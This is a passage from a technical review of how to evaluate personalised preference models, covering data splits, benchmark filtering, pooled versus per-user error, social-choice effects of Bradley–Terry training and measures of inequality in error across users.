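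The table allows a rough estimate of the room for improvement in TL;DR. If all five annotators judged every pair, 51 per cent of pairs had no dissenter, 22 per cent had one, and 27 per cent had two and so counted as highly contested. Average agreement with the majority is then 0.51 + 0.22 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.6, or about 0.85. Dong and colleagues think human consistency is unlikely to exceed 0.9, which would leave room to improve by about five percentage points. The simulated users have a ceiling of 1, so the room is 41 to 49 points in P-SOUPS and 7 to 67 in PersonalLLM, depending on the user.

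The results followed this pattern. Personalisation helped most on P-SOUPS, while nearly all the methods performed about equally well on TL;DR. Three datasets, two of them simulated, are limited evidence for a general rule, but the reasoning behind it doesn't depend on them. The check cannot show whether a given method will achieve the gains that disagreement makes possible. For example, Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable gain on Community Alignment, although its annotators disagree.

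In a small panel, each user's own vote counts towards the majority, which inflates agreement. Five people choosing at random would each agree with the majority 69 per cent of the time. Comparing each user with the majority of the *other* users lowers this figure to 50 per cent. None of these checks works on PRISM, because no two participants judged the same pair.

### Splitting the data without leaks

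To test a model on new users, the evaluator removes all of a person's comparisons from training. A personalised model then receives a fixed number of that person's earlier choices and predicts the later ones.

The number of earlier choices should match what a real system would have. Dong and colleagues tried 30, 100 and 300 choices with simulated users, and the best method came close to the accuracy of a model trained on a user's full data. Eldagla and colleagues used data from real people in Community Alignment and found that learning from five choices lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points compared with treating the new user like everyone else. Learning from more choices neither lowered nor raised accuracy.

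Comparisons from one conversation must all go in the training set or all in the test set, because later turns contain the text of earlier ones. In PRISM, later turns also come from the model the user had just rated highest. Splitting the comparisons within a turn leaks even more information. If training includes a user's preference for A over B and for B over C, a test on A against C measures very little. Eldagla and colleagues kept each turn whole, which prevents leaks within a turn but not between turns. Leaks between turns can matter too, since Raj's improvement in predicting ratings shrank when the test ratings came from a separate conversation.

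*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these precautions. It first divides the users into training, validation and test groups. It then orders each user's conversations by time and uses the first half to learn about the user, the next 20 per cent to check what the method has learned, and the last 30 per cent to test its predictions.

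Test data can also leak into training when several users judge the same pairs. If nine annotators' choices on a pair are in the training data and the tenth's is in the test, the model can memorise what the majority chose. This raises the average accuracy, but it also widens the gap between users. Suppose that on unfamiliar pairs a model picks the majority's answer 70 per cent of the time, regardless of who is judging. A user who agrees with the majority on 90 per cent of pairs gets an accuracy of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66 per cent, and one who agrees on 40 per cent gets 46 per cent. If the model has memorised every majority choice, their accuracies become 90 and 40 per cent. The gap grows from 20 points to 50, even though the two users' preferences haven't changed. To measure performance on new pairs, an evaluator should therefore hold out each shared pair for all users.

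### How filtering changes who is measured

Researchers often discard users with little data and pairs that seem uninteresting. Ryan and colleagues did both to build PersonalRewardBench, a benchmark for personalised models. They started from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed language models.

| Step | Chatbot Arena users | PRISM users |
|---|---|---|
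| Before filtering | 13,383 | 1,396 |
| At least five pairs | 1,004 | 1,294 |
| Prompts on which reasonable people could disagree | 353 | 734 |
| Pairs on which AI judges disagreed | 131 | 720 |

Elsewhere the paper gives 723 users for PRISM, which matches the sizes of its three groups. After filtering, one per cent of the Chatbot Arena users and about half of the PRISM users remain. The first step removes 92 per cent of the Chatbot Arena users, so the benchmark covers people who came back often or stayed long, and they may want different things from casual visitors.

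GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, carried out the second step and agreed with the researchers' own labels 83 per cent of the time. In the third step, five language models judged each pair, and Ryan and colleagues removed the pairs on which all five agreed. They reasoned that such pairs were either too obvious or showed a user choosing a bad answer by mistake or out of mischief. One prompt removed at this step asked for films like the video game Factorio, even though the best answer seems to be a matter of taste.

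The third filter can hide the people a per-user evaluation is meant to find. Suppose two users each judge 100 pairs, and the AI judges are unanimous on 60 of them. The first user agrees with the judges on 54 of those 60 pairs, and the second on only 36. If the preference model predicts the judges' choice on all 60, and predicts 22 of the other 40 correctly for each user, its accuracy is 76 per cent for the first user and 58 per cent for the second. After the filter removes the 60 unanimous pairs, accuracy is 55 per cent for both. The filter lowers the average and also removes the 18-point difference between the users, because the second user's disagreement was mainly in the removed pairs.

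The benchmark leaves out the easy pairs, so accuracy on it does not estimate accuracy in use. A large Llama model with no information about the user scored 57 per cent on the Chatbot Arena part and 54 per cent on the PRISM part.

Each user in PersonalRewardBench is also left with few pairs. The median user has 7 in the Chatbot Arena part and 22 in the PRISM part. Setting aside 30 per cent for testing gives about two test pairs for the Chatbot Arena user and seven for the PRISM user. With two test pairs, a user's accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. The 22 PRISM pairs typically come from five conversations, so they are less varied than their number suggests. Ryan and colleagues found that each extra pair from a Chatbot Arena user improved predictions by about 0.8 percentage points. They did not find the same pattern for PRISM, and they suspect that the extra PRISM pairs mostly repeat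 a topic. PersonalRewardBench can therefore be used to compare methods across many users, but not to rank users by how well a model serves them.

### A benchmark built from rubrics

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, April 2026) is a different benchmark with almost the same name. It takes questions that people asked, each with a list of points that the person wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered those points and another that avoided them. The benchmark counts the first answer as the user's choice instead of using recorded choices.

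This design is meant to make the two answers differ only in how well they meet the user's personal requirements. Human raters scored the chosen answers between 4.8 and 4.9 out of 5 for meeting those requirements, and the rejected ones between 1.4 and 1.5. The design doesn't fully succeed, because the rejected answers also scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on accuracy, relevance and helpfulness.

The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 75.94 per cent in one of the three subject areas, though it may have had an advantage in judging answers that it had written. The models saw only the question and the answers, with no information about the user, so the result shows how often a generally good answer was also the personalised one, and how much a model could gain from knowing the user. Ma and colleagues instead take it as evidence that preference models struggle with personal preferences.

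The benchmark has 2,830 pairs but only one question per user, so each user's measured error is either 0 or 1. An evaluator can average these errors over users but can't tell how widely error rates vary between users.

### More users or more comparisons from each

With a fixed budget, an evaluator has to choose between recruiting more people and asking each person for more. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound that helps with this choice. Suppose the evaluator draws m users at random and collects n comparisons from each. For a given model and a loss between 0 and 1, the average loss in the sample differs from the average in the population, with probability at least 1 − δ, by no more than

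$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,g\,m\left(\frac{W}{n} + B\right)}\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

W is the variance of the loss within a typical user, and B is the variance of the average loss between users. Only W is divided by n, so more comparisons from the same people average out the variation within each person but cannot make up for having drawn an unusual set of people. The bound falls to zero as m grows, even with one comparison from each person, whereas increasing n alone can only lower it to a level that depends on m.

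The table uses a budget of 10,000 comparisons, with W = 0.20, B = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. These values describe a model that is wrong about 30 per cent of the time, with an error rate that has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across users. The last column gives the standard error of a single user's estimate, √(W/n).

| Users | Comparisons from each | Bound for the population average | Standard error for one user |
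|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 27 points | 1.4 points |
| 100 | 100 | 4.4 points | 4.5 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.6 points | 14 points |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.3 points | 45 points |

With 100 users, even an infinite number of comparisons from each would only lower the bound from 4.4 points to 4.2. Barreto and colleagues conclude that one comparison per user is best in theory, but they aim to estimate or reduce the average loss, which doesn't require knowing any particular person's error. The last row is useless for per-user evaluation, and the third row is not much better, since the noise in each estimate exceeds the real differences between users.

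The second row shows those differences fairly clearly, but a sample of 100 people may miss those with rare preferences. If 2 per cent of the population share an unusual pattern of preferences, a random sample of 100 has a 13 per cent chance of containing none of them. The evaluator could avoid the worst weaknesses of both designs by collecting 100 comparisons from each of 50 people and one from each of 5,000 others. The large group alone would estimate the population average to within 1.8 points, and the small one would show how far individuals depart from it. If rare preferences are the main concern, the group giving 100 comparisons each has to be larger, which requires a bigger budget.

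Recruiting a new participant takes extra time that the formula leaves out. PRISM's participants took 70 minutes on average, including a survey about themselves. Each new participant has to fill out that survey, but an existing participant can provide more data without repeating it.

### A checklist for the data

1. Give each person one pseudonymous identifier, and keep it on every comparison through to the final results.
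2. Work backwards from the test set. If 30 per cent of the data will go to testing and each user needs 50 test comparisons, collect about 170 per user.
3. Have all users judge a common set of pairs, and let them write some prompts of their own.
4. Show each user some pairs again after a delay, with the two answers in the opposite order.
5. Include both deliberately varied answers and ordinary ones, and record which are which.
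6. Calculate each user's agreement with the majority of the other users before training a personalised model.
7. Keep whole conversations on one side of the split, hold out shared pairs for all users at once, and report known and new users separately.
8. Count users and pairs after every filter, and calculate the errors with and without it.

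## Averaging over comparisons or over users

An evaluator who has measured each user's error still needs an overall figure to compare one model with another. Pooled error averages over all comparisons, so someone who supplied 200 test comparisons counts twenty times as much as someone who supplied ten. User-averaged error counts each person once. For m users, where user u has n_u test comparisons and an estimated error Ê_u, the formulas are:

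$$\hat{E}_{\text{pool}} = \frac{\sum_u n_u \hat{E}_u}{\sum_u n_u}, \qquad \hat{E}_{\text{user}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_u \hat{E}_u$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\hat{E}_{\text{pool}} - \hat{E}_{\text{user}} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(n_u, \hat{E}_u)}{\bar{n}}$$

where n̄ is the average number of comparisons per user. The covariance is zero if everyone supplies the same amount of data, or if the amount is unrelated to the error. It is negative if users with more data tend to have lower errors, and pooled error then makes the model look better than it is for the average user.

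### Two models that change places

Suppose 80 frequent users give 50 comparisons each and 20 occasional users give 10 each. That makes 4,000 comparisons from the frequent users and 200 from the occasional ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for frequent users | 75% | 72% |
| Accuracy for occasional users | 45% | 65% |
| Correct predictions, frequent users | 3,000 | 2,880 |
| Correct predictions, occasional users | 90 | 130 |
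| Pooled accuracy | 3,090 / 4,200 = 73.6% | 3,010 / 4,200 = 71.7% |
| User-averaged accuracy | 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 45 = 69.0% | 0.8 × 72 + 0.2 × 65 = 70.6% |

Pooled accuracy favours model A and user-averaged accuracy favours model B. Model A does worse than chance for occasional users, but this hardly affects its pooled accuracy because they supply less than 5 per cent of the comparisons, despite being a fifth of the users. Model A's pooled error is 4.6 points below its user-averaged error, while the gap for model B is only 1.1 points.

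Medical statisticians face the same choice when a trial assigns treatments to whole clusters of people, such as hospitals, schools or villages. Kahan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, give the example of a treatment that improves an outcome by 5 in three clusters of 10 people and by 1 in three clusters of 100. The average effect is 1.4 per person but 3 per cluster. They add that when the measure is a difference in means or proportions, the two averages differ only if the treatment's effect, and not just the outcome, depends on cluster size.

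The same rule applies to preference models. If model A were 3 points better for everyone, it would lead by 3 points on both averages, even if both models did much worse for occasional users. The ranking changes in the example because model A is 3 points better for frequent users and 20 points worse for occasional ones. An evaluator can check for a reversal by plotting the difference in the two models' accuracy for each user against the amount of data from that user.

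There are good reasons to expect a preference model to be more accurate for users who supply more comparisons. People who dislike a chatbot's answers may stop using it, and a model usually trains on more data from the people who stay. Gowaikar and colleagues found signs of this relationship in Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of choices between generated images. PickScore, a preference model trained on it, had an average accuracy of 60.0 per cent over all users whose choices appeared in its training data, but 65.4 per cent over those with more than 20 test comparisons. For users outside the training data, the figures were 60.0 and 64.2 per cent. Having few comparisons makes a user's measured accuracy noisier, but that alone would not systematically lower the average. However, CLIP, the general image model that PickScore was built on, was no more accurate for new users with over 20 comparisons than for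 new users as a whole. PickScore's accuracy also showed no clear trend with the number of *training* comparisons from each user.

### Which average to report

Pooled error estimates how often the model will be wrong about the next comparison, if future comparisons come from the same people in the same proportions. User-averaged error estimates how often it is wrong for a randomly chosen test user. Kahan and colleagues choose between such averages according to what the decision is about. If a hospital programme aims to reduce deaths, every patient should count equally. If it aims to change how doctors prescribe antibiotics, it may make more sense to count every doctor equally, however many patients each one treats.

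Often neither average describes the people who will use the finished system, because annotators are rarely a random sample of them. Survey researchers correct for this by weighting. They divide people into groups and give each member of group s the weight P_s/S_s, where P_s is the group's share of the target population and S_s its share of the sample. Applied to per-user errors, this gives a population-weighted error:

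$$\hat{E}_{\text{pop}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_u \frac{P_{s(u)}}{S_{s(u)}}\,\hat{E}_u = \sum_s P_s \hat{E}_s$$

Here s(u) is the group that user u belongs to, and Ê_s is the user-averaged error within group s.

In the example, suppose occasional users make up 40 per cent of the system's eventual users. Each occasional user gets a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2 and each frequent user a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Accuracy is then 63.0 per cent for model A and 69.2 per cent for model B. If occasional users make up only 10 per cent, model A is more accurate, at 72.0 per cent against 71.3. The two models are equally accurate when occasional users are about 13 per cent of the population, so a developer who knows only that the true share is well above 13 per cent can choose model B with some confidence. Reporting this crossover point is often more useful than defending one exact set of weights.

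Eckman, Ma and colleagues applied such weights to training data in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025). They simulated a population in which half the people were more inclined than the other half to call a tweet offensive, then trained classifiers on annotator pools that under-represented the more sensitive half. Where the less sensitive annotators made up two thirds of the pool, the weights were 0.75 for them and 1.5 for the others. They applied these weights by duplicating every label from the more sensitive annotators. Training on the unbalanced pools made the classifiers' probabilities less accurate, and duplicating the labels largely corrected this.

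The F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, hardly changed in any of these tests, so it would not have revealed the problem on its own. Results for hate speech, which was rare in the data, were unstable, and duplication helped there only on tweets that annotators disagreed about.

Weighting also depends on having the right groups. It assumes that the annotators in a group resemble the future users in that group, and it can't represent anyone whose group has no annotators. Giving a small group a large weight makes the result depend heavily on a few people.

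### Scoring each annotator before averaging

Research on annotator disagreement has used the user-averaged approach for some time. In *Architectural Sweet Spots for Modeling Human Label Variation*, Heinisch, Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict how individual annotators would judge arguments, for example whether a conclusion follows from its premise. They calculated an F1 score for each annotator and then averaged the scores, because this better reflects how well a model represents each person and lets them compare people.

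The choice mattered because the five annotators had supplied very different amounts of data. They had 524, 443, 266, 238 and 68 test labels on whether a conclusion follows. Pooling these labels would have given the annotator with the most labels 34 per cent of the weight and the one with the fewest 4 per cent, instead of 20 per cent each. The annotator with the fewest test labels also had the fewest training labels, 85 against 739 for the annotator with the most. When Heinisch and colleagues trained a separate model for each annotator, the average score was 44.0 out of 100, but the annotator with the least data had a score of 34.1, which would barely have affected a pooled result.

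The F1 score of the pooled labels generally differs from the average of the annotators' F1 scores, even when every annotator supplies the same amount of data, because F1 combines counts of several kinds of error in a ratio. Accuracy is an average over single predictions, so averaging within annotators first changes only the weight of each prediction.

### When pooling is the better choice

Pooling suits a system whose users contribute data in proportion to how much they use it. If a chatbot asks for a comparison in one of every hundred conversations, someone who has ten times as many conversations will supply about ten times as many comparisons. Pooled error then estimates the share of future comparisons that the model will get wrong, which is relevant to a developer who wants to reduce the total number of mistakes. This reasoning does not apply to paid annotators, because the number of comparisons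 they supply depends on their contracts.

Pooled error is also less affected by chance. For the 100 users in the example, the standard error of model A's accuracy is 0.67 points with pooling and 0.89 points with user averaging. The occasional users account for 62 per cent of the variance of the user average, because each has only ten comparisons but counts as much as someone with 50. If they had supplied one comparison each, the standard error of the user average would have been 2.3 points. The lower variance does not justify substituting pooled accuracy for the user average, because in the example this would reduce the standard error by 0.2 points but introduce a bias of 4.6 points.

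A mixed-effects model estimates an overall average while letting each user differ from it. Kahan and colleagues warn that it can be biased for both averages when cluster size is related to the result. It gives each user a weight proportional to 1/(B + W/n_u), where B and W are the variances between and within users, as before. These variances differ between preference models, so the weights do too. In the example, the occasional users would get about 12 per cent of the weight for model A and 5 per cent for model B. The estimates would be about 71.4 and 71.6 per cent, but they are not comparable because they use different weights. If an evaluator uses a mixed-effects model, it is safer to fit it to each user's difference between the two preference models and to report the plain averages as well.

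The variance argument is stronger for training than for evaluation. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off between the bias from treating different people as alike and the variance from fitting a separate model to each person's few comparisons. One of its methods combines a shared part with a small individual part, like the personalised models described earlier. Another divides users into clusters and fits one model to each cluster.

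### What a model learns from pooled choices

Developers who pool choices in training also average over users, though less visibly. With only two answers, as we saw, the fitted score gap matches the share of people who choose each one. With more answers, a single set of scores has to fit every pair at once. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) ask what those scores represent and whether developers should want them.

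Shirali and colleagues assume that each type of user has a utility for every answer, a number for how much that type values it, and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula. A developer who can deliver only one answer to everybody needs to combine these utilities. They show that, under mild conditions, the combination has to be a weighted sum if the resulting ranking is to depend only on what can be inferred from people's choices. This is because adding ten to all of one type's utilities would change neither its choices nor the ranking by weighted sum, but it could change which type is worst off, and therefore the result of a rule that protects the worst-off. Weighting everyone equally gives average utility.

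Standard training does not maximise average utility. If r(y, u) is the utility of answer y to type u, the share of people who choose y over z is the left-hand side of

$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[\sigma(r(y,u) - r(z,u))\big] \neq \sigma\big(\mathbb{E}_u[r(y,u) - r(z,u)]\big)$$

whereas scores equal to average utility would predict the right-hand side. The two sides generally differ because σ flattens out. A utility gap of 2 already produces the preferred choice 88 per cent of the time, so a gap of 5, at 99 per cent, has little more effect on the data.

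Shirali and colleagues give an example with three answers and two equally common types of user, here called X and Y. The last row follows from the formula above.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to type X | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility to type Y | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average utility | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |
| Chance of beating one of the other two | 53.6% | 51.1% | 45.2% |

Answer 2 has the highest average utility and wins a majority of choices against each of the other answers, with 50.2 per cent against answer 1 and 52.0 per cent against answer 3. But a preference model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair ranks answer 1 first, because answer 1 beats answer 3 by a wider margin than answer 2 does.

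It follows the Borda count instead, as the first section mentioned. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the lowest possible log loss, the slope with respect to each answer's score is zero, which requires

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y \succ z)\big]$$

where z is a rival answer drawn at random and P(y ≻ z) is the share of people who prefer y to it. The right-hand side is y's average chance of winning, its Borda score. The left-hand side rises whenever r(y) rises. The answer with the higher Borda score must therefore get the higher fitted score.

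The ranking depends on which rival answers the developer included, because the average runs over them. In the example, if answer 3 makes up 2 per cent of the sampled answers, the fitted model ranks answer 2 first. At 4 per cent, it ranks answer 1 first. Users' preferences are the same in both cases, and more data would not fix the problem. Halpern and colleagues add that including several paraphrases of one answer causes the same problem, because it gives that answer extra weight as a rival.

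To see how often this might matter, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and estimated each political group's utility for each response option. Changing how often the options appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions, about 20 per cent, and the top option for 136. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23 per cent of the sampling probability from one option to another was enough to change the ranking. The options were survey responses, not chatbot answers, and the utilities came from a model of how people respond, so the figures show only that the effect can occur without contrived preferences.

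In another of their examples, three types of user differ over the length of summaries. One type strongly prefers long summaries and another strongly prefers short ones, with utilities of 4 for the favourite length, 1 for medium and 0 for the opposite. The third slightly prefers medium, with a utility of 1 for medium and 0 for the other lengths. Short and long summaries each have an average utility of 1.33 and medium ones an average of 1, but medium wins 50.3 per cent of choices against either and comes first in the fitted ranking. Shirali and colleagues call this promoting mediocrity, though it can also be seen as a reasonable compromise. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over ones that split people, which some developers may want. The objection is then that training favours such answers without anyone having decided that it should.

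Another common step is to merge users' choices by majority vote before training. Halpern and colleagues explain that the fitted model then ranks answers by how many rivals they beat (the Copeland rule), which would put answer 2 first in the three-answer example. The results so far also assume that the model can give each answer any score. A real preference model calculates scores from shared parameters, and Halpern and colleagues describe cases where a linear model ranks one answer above another even though every user prefers the second. The proof shows that such cases exist but does not establish how common they are.

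### Why pooled choices cannot reveal average utility

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives a simpler case with two answers. Seventy per cent of users prefer the first answer by 1 unit of utility, and 30 per cent prefer the second by M units. If M is 10, the first answer gives users 2.3 units less utility on average than the second (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3). But the first answer wins 51.2 per cent of choices, so the fitted model scores it higher. Raising M to 1,000 would barely change the fitted scores.

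More data of the same kind cannot fix this. If every user preferred the first answer by 0.047 units, it would also win 51.2 per cent of choices, and would be the better answer for everyone. The two populations produce identical pooled data, but the better answer is different for each. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably learn the ranking by average utility without information about who made which choice.

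Giving every user equal weight in training would stop prolific users from dominating, but each choice would still count the same whether the user cared a little or a lot. User-averaged accuracy has the same limitation. In the example, a model that ranks the first answer higher has the better user-averaged accuracy, 51.2 per cent against 48.8, but would lead to the worse outcome on average.

Average utility also has a weakness as a target, because comparing utilities across people requires assuming that everyone's choices are equally noisy at the same strength of preference. The Bradley–Terry formula estimates strength of preference from consistency, so an annotator who always chooses the same way appears to care more than one who wavers, even if the first is only more careful.

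### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose a change to training that recovers the ranking by average utility in some populations. Where standard training minimises log loss, the sign estimator minimises the number of wrong choices:

$$\hat{r} = \arg\min_r \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[r(x_i,y_i^+) \le r(x_i,y_i^-)\big]$$

In other words, it looks for the model with the highest pooled accuracy. This works if users' utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, so that for every user who values an answer some amount above the average, another values it the same amount below. Then the answer in a pair that users choose more than half the time also has the higher average utility.

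Two equally common types are always symmetric in this sense, so with enough data the sign estimator would correctly put answer 2 first in the three-answer example. That could require a lot of data, since telling 50.2 per cent from 50 takes more than 200,000 comparisons of that one pair. The 70/30 example is not symmetric, and there the sign estimator would choose the same wrong answer as standard training. It fails in the summary-length example for the same reason.

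To test the method, Aouad and colleagues used 200 simulated users, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 interview questions. For 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers, GPT-4o-mini estimated the probability that each simulated user would prefer one answer to the other. The researchers fitted a utility function to each simulated user and treated the average of these functions as the truth. They then trained models on sampled choices, without labels showing which user had made each one.

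| | Standard training | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle from the true average utility | 63° | 41° |
| Disagreement with the population's average preference | 12% | 8% |

Each utility function is a list of weights on features of the text, and the angle measures how much the learned weights differ in direction from the true average. Zero degrees would be a perfect match, and 90 degrees would mean no relation. The disagreement rate is easier to interpret because it is the share of pairs that the model ranks differently from the true average.

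The researchers did not make the simulated users symmetric, so the improvement suggests that the method can tolerate some departure from its main assumption. The method also did better than an algorithm that used each user's identity to sort users into two, three or five clusters. But a language model simulating 200 people may miss much of how real people differ. On average, two simulated users' probabilities for the same pair differed by only 10 percentage points.

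The sign estimator also has practical drawbacks. Its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes eight times as much data. The usual rate in statistics is the square root, which requires four times as much. Counting wrong choices also gives a training algorithm no slope to follow, so Aouad and colleagues replaced the count with a smooth curve that they gradually made steeper.

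Aouad and colleagues also explain which users standard training neglects. When differences between answers follow a normal distribution, the fitted weights are an average over users in which each user counts in proportion to the variance of their choices. That variance is 0.25 for someone who picks each answer half the time and about 0.01 for someone who picks the same answer 99 per cent of the time. As a user's preferences become stronger, their weight in this average falls at about the same rate as their utilities grow, so their influence levels off instead of vanishing. Aouad and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they conclude that users with extremely strong preferences are ignored in the limit.

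### Extra information that would help

The simplest addition to the data is a second choice from the same person. The first section described two populations, one where everyone picks A 70 per cent of the time and one where 70 per cent of people always pick A. If the same person judges the pair twice, independently, the chance of A both times is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 in the first population and 0.70 in the second. Shirali and colleagues use two choices from the same person to estimate how much utilities vary between users, and then to correct the training loss. The correction is approximate, but it requires knowing only which two choices came from the same person.

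With a choice from every type of user on every pair, they can recover average utility exactly. The method keeps only the comparisons on which all types agree. For types with utility gaps Δ₁ to Δ_K, the odds that they all choose A, as against all choosing B, are

$$\prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\sigma(\Delta_k)}{\sigma(-\Delta_k)} = e^{\Delta_1 + \dots + \Delta_K}$$

so unanimous choices reveal the sum of the gaps, and hence their average. In a test with three simulated types who preferred long, short or medium-length text, this raised a preference model's agreement with average utility from 89.6 to 93.9 per cent. The researchers obtained unanimous labels by sampling the simulated users' choices again and again until they agreed, which would be expensive with real people. They also prove that, with more than three types, any loss of this kind that recovers average utility must discard every comparison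 on which users disagree. When there is enough data on each type, they suggest fitting a separate preference model to each one and averaging the scores.

Developers could also record how long each choice takes. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use a standard psychological model in which people gather evidence until it reaches a threshold, so strong preferences lead to quick decisions. They prove that choices and response times together reveal average utility, even if each anonymous user makes only one choice. In tests on simulated data and on people choosing between smaller payments soon and larger ones later, their method came close to one given the threshold in advance, while a method based on choices alone remained biased no matter how much data it used.

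The proof assumes that everyone has the same threshold, so it again treats a cautious person and an indifferent one alike. Response times also include the time spent reading chatbot answers, which is greater for longer answers. Echenique and colleagues discuss an adjustment for time not spent deciding, but standard preference datasets do not yet record response times, so they cannot be used to test how well the adjustment would work.

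## Describing the spread and the worst-served users

In the 80/20 example, the two models have similar user-averaged errors, 31.0 per cent for model A and 29.4 per cent for model B. But model A's error is 55 per cent for occasional users and 25 per cent for frequent users, while model B's is 35 and 28 per cent. An evaluator can capture this difference by reporting the error for the worst-served users or by measuring how much error varies between users. The choice of measure is partly moral. *Comparing Distributions of Environmental Outcomes for Regulatory Environmental Justice Analysis* points out that choosing an inequality index amounts to choosing a rule for ranking social outcomes.

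In the formulas below, Ē is the user-averaged error and m is again the number of users.

### The error of the worst-served users

The simplest measure is the highest error of any user:

$$E_{\max} = \max_u E_u$$

Gowaikar and colleagues call this a model's "equality" and base it on the work of the political philosopher John Rawls. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice*, Rawls's difference principle allows inequalities that leave the least advantaged better off than strict equality would. Applied to preference models, the principle favours the model with the lowest maximum error, which is model B, at 35 per cent against 55.

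The maximum depends on one person, who may simply have been unlucky in a short test. Rawls did not have a single person in mind either. According to Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006), in *Who are the least advantaged?*, Rawls gave priority to the total or average benefit of a least advantaged *group*, which includes more than the very worst off. The mean error of the worst-served share q of users is closer to that idea:

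$$W_q = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} E_{(j)}, \qquad k = qm$$

Here E_(1) is the highest error, E_(2) the next highest, and so on. With q = 0.2, this is the mean error of the worst-served fifth. In the example, those are the 20 occasional users, so the figures are again 55 and 35 per cent.

The share of users counted as worst-served should be no larger than the smallest group the evaluator wants to detect. If 5 of 100 users had an error of 55 per cent and the rest had 25 per cent, the mean error would be 40 per cent for the worst-served tenth and 32.5 per cent for the worst-served fifth. The mean for the tenth shows the problem more clearly but is based on half as many users.

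### Gaps and standard deviation

The largest gap is the difference between the highest and lowest errors:

$$G_{\max} = \max_u E_u - \min_u E_u$$

The gap between the best-served and worst-served users is 30 points for model A and 7 for model B. Gowaikar and colleagues also call this measure Rawlsian, but it is a measure of strict equality, because a developer can shrink the gap by serving the best-served user worse. Harper, Ruder and colleagues (2013) give an example in *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses*, in which four people have health scores of 10, 8, 4 and 2. Moving a point from the first person to the second brings everyone else closer to the highest score, although the two least healthy people gain nothing.

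The standard deviation uses every user's error:

$$\mathrm{SD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_u (E_u - \bar{E})^2}$$

The standard deviation is 12 points for model A and 2.8 for model B. (Gowaikar and colleagues' printed formula lacks the square, so it would always give zero.) Squaring gives extra weight to people far from the average. Under model A, occasional users are 24 points above the average error and frequent users 6 points below it, so the occasional users account for 80 per cent of the variance. The standard deviation treats an unusually low error as just as much a departure from equality as an unusually high one.

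### The Gini coefficient and the Kuznets ratio

Economists usually measure income inequality relative to average income, so that the result is the same in dollars and in yen. The Gini coefficient does this with the differences between all pairs of people:

$$G = \frac{\sum_u\sum_v |E_u - E_v|}{2m^2\bar{E}}$$

The Gini coefficient is half the average difference in error between two randomly chosen users, divided by the average error. It is zero when every user has the same error. Under model A, two random users' errors differ by 9.6 points on average, and dividing half of that, 4.8, by the average error of 31 gives 0.155. The coefficient for model B is 0.038.

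The Gini coefficient measures inequality across the whole population and gives no special priority to the worst off. If one user's error falls by a point and another's rises by a point, the effect on the coefficient depends on how many users rank between them, not on how large their errors are.

The Kuznets ratio compares the two ends of the distribution. With the usual share of a fifth, it is

$$K_{20} = \frac{\text{mean error of the worst-served fifth}}{\text{mean error of the best-served fifth}}$$

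The ratio equals 1 when the best-served and worst-served fifths of users have the same mean error, and it leaves out the users in between. It is 2.20 for model A and 1.25 for model B.

Gowaikar and colleagues define the ratio with sums instead of means, which can distort it when the number of users does not divide evenly into fifths. In their test on street views with 22 people, they report a ratio of 1.37, an average accuracy of 51.1 per cent and a largest gap of 6.6 points. With that average and gap, the ratio could be at most about 1.14. A fifth of 22 is 4.4, so they may have divided the total for five people by the total for four, which would give 1.25 even if the model served everyone equally.

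### Relative measures change when accuracy replaces error

The gap and the standard deviation are the same for error and accuracy, but the relative measures are not.

| | Model A, error | Model B, error | Model A, accuracy | Model B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap (points) | 30 | 7 | 30 | 7 |
| Standard deviation (points) | 12.0 | 2.8 | 12.0 | 2.8 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.155 | 0.038 | 0.070 | 0.016 |
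| Kuznets ratio (larger mean over smaller) | 2.20 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 1.11 |

The differences between users are the same in both halves of the table, but the Gini coefficient divides them by the average error in one and by the average accuracy in the other:

$$G_{\text{error}} \times \bar{E} = G_{\text{accuracy}} \times (1-\bar{E})$$

If model A's error fell by 10 points for every user, the Gini coefficient of errors would rise from 0.155 to 0.229, while the Gini coefficient of accuracies would fall from 0.070 to 0.061.

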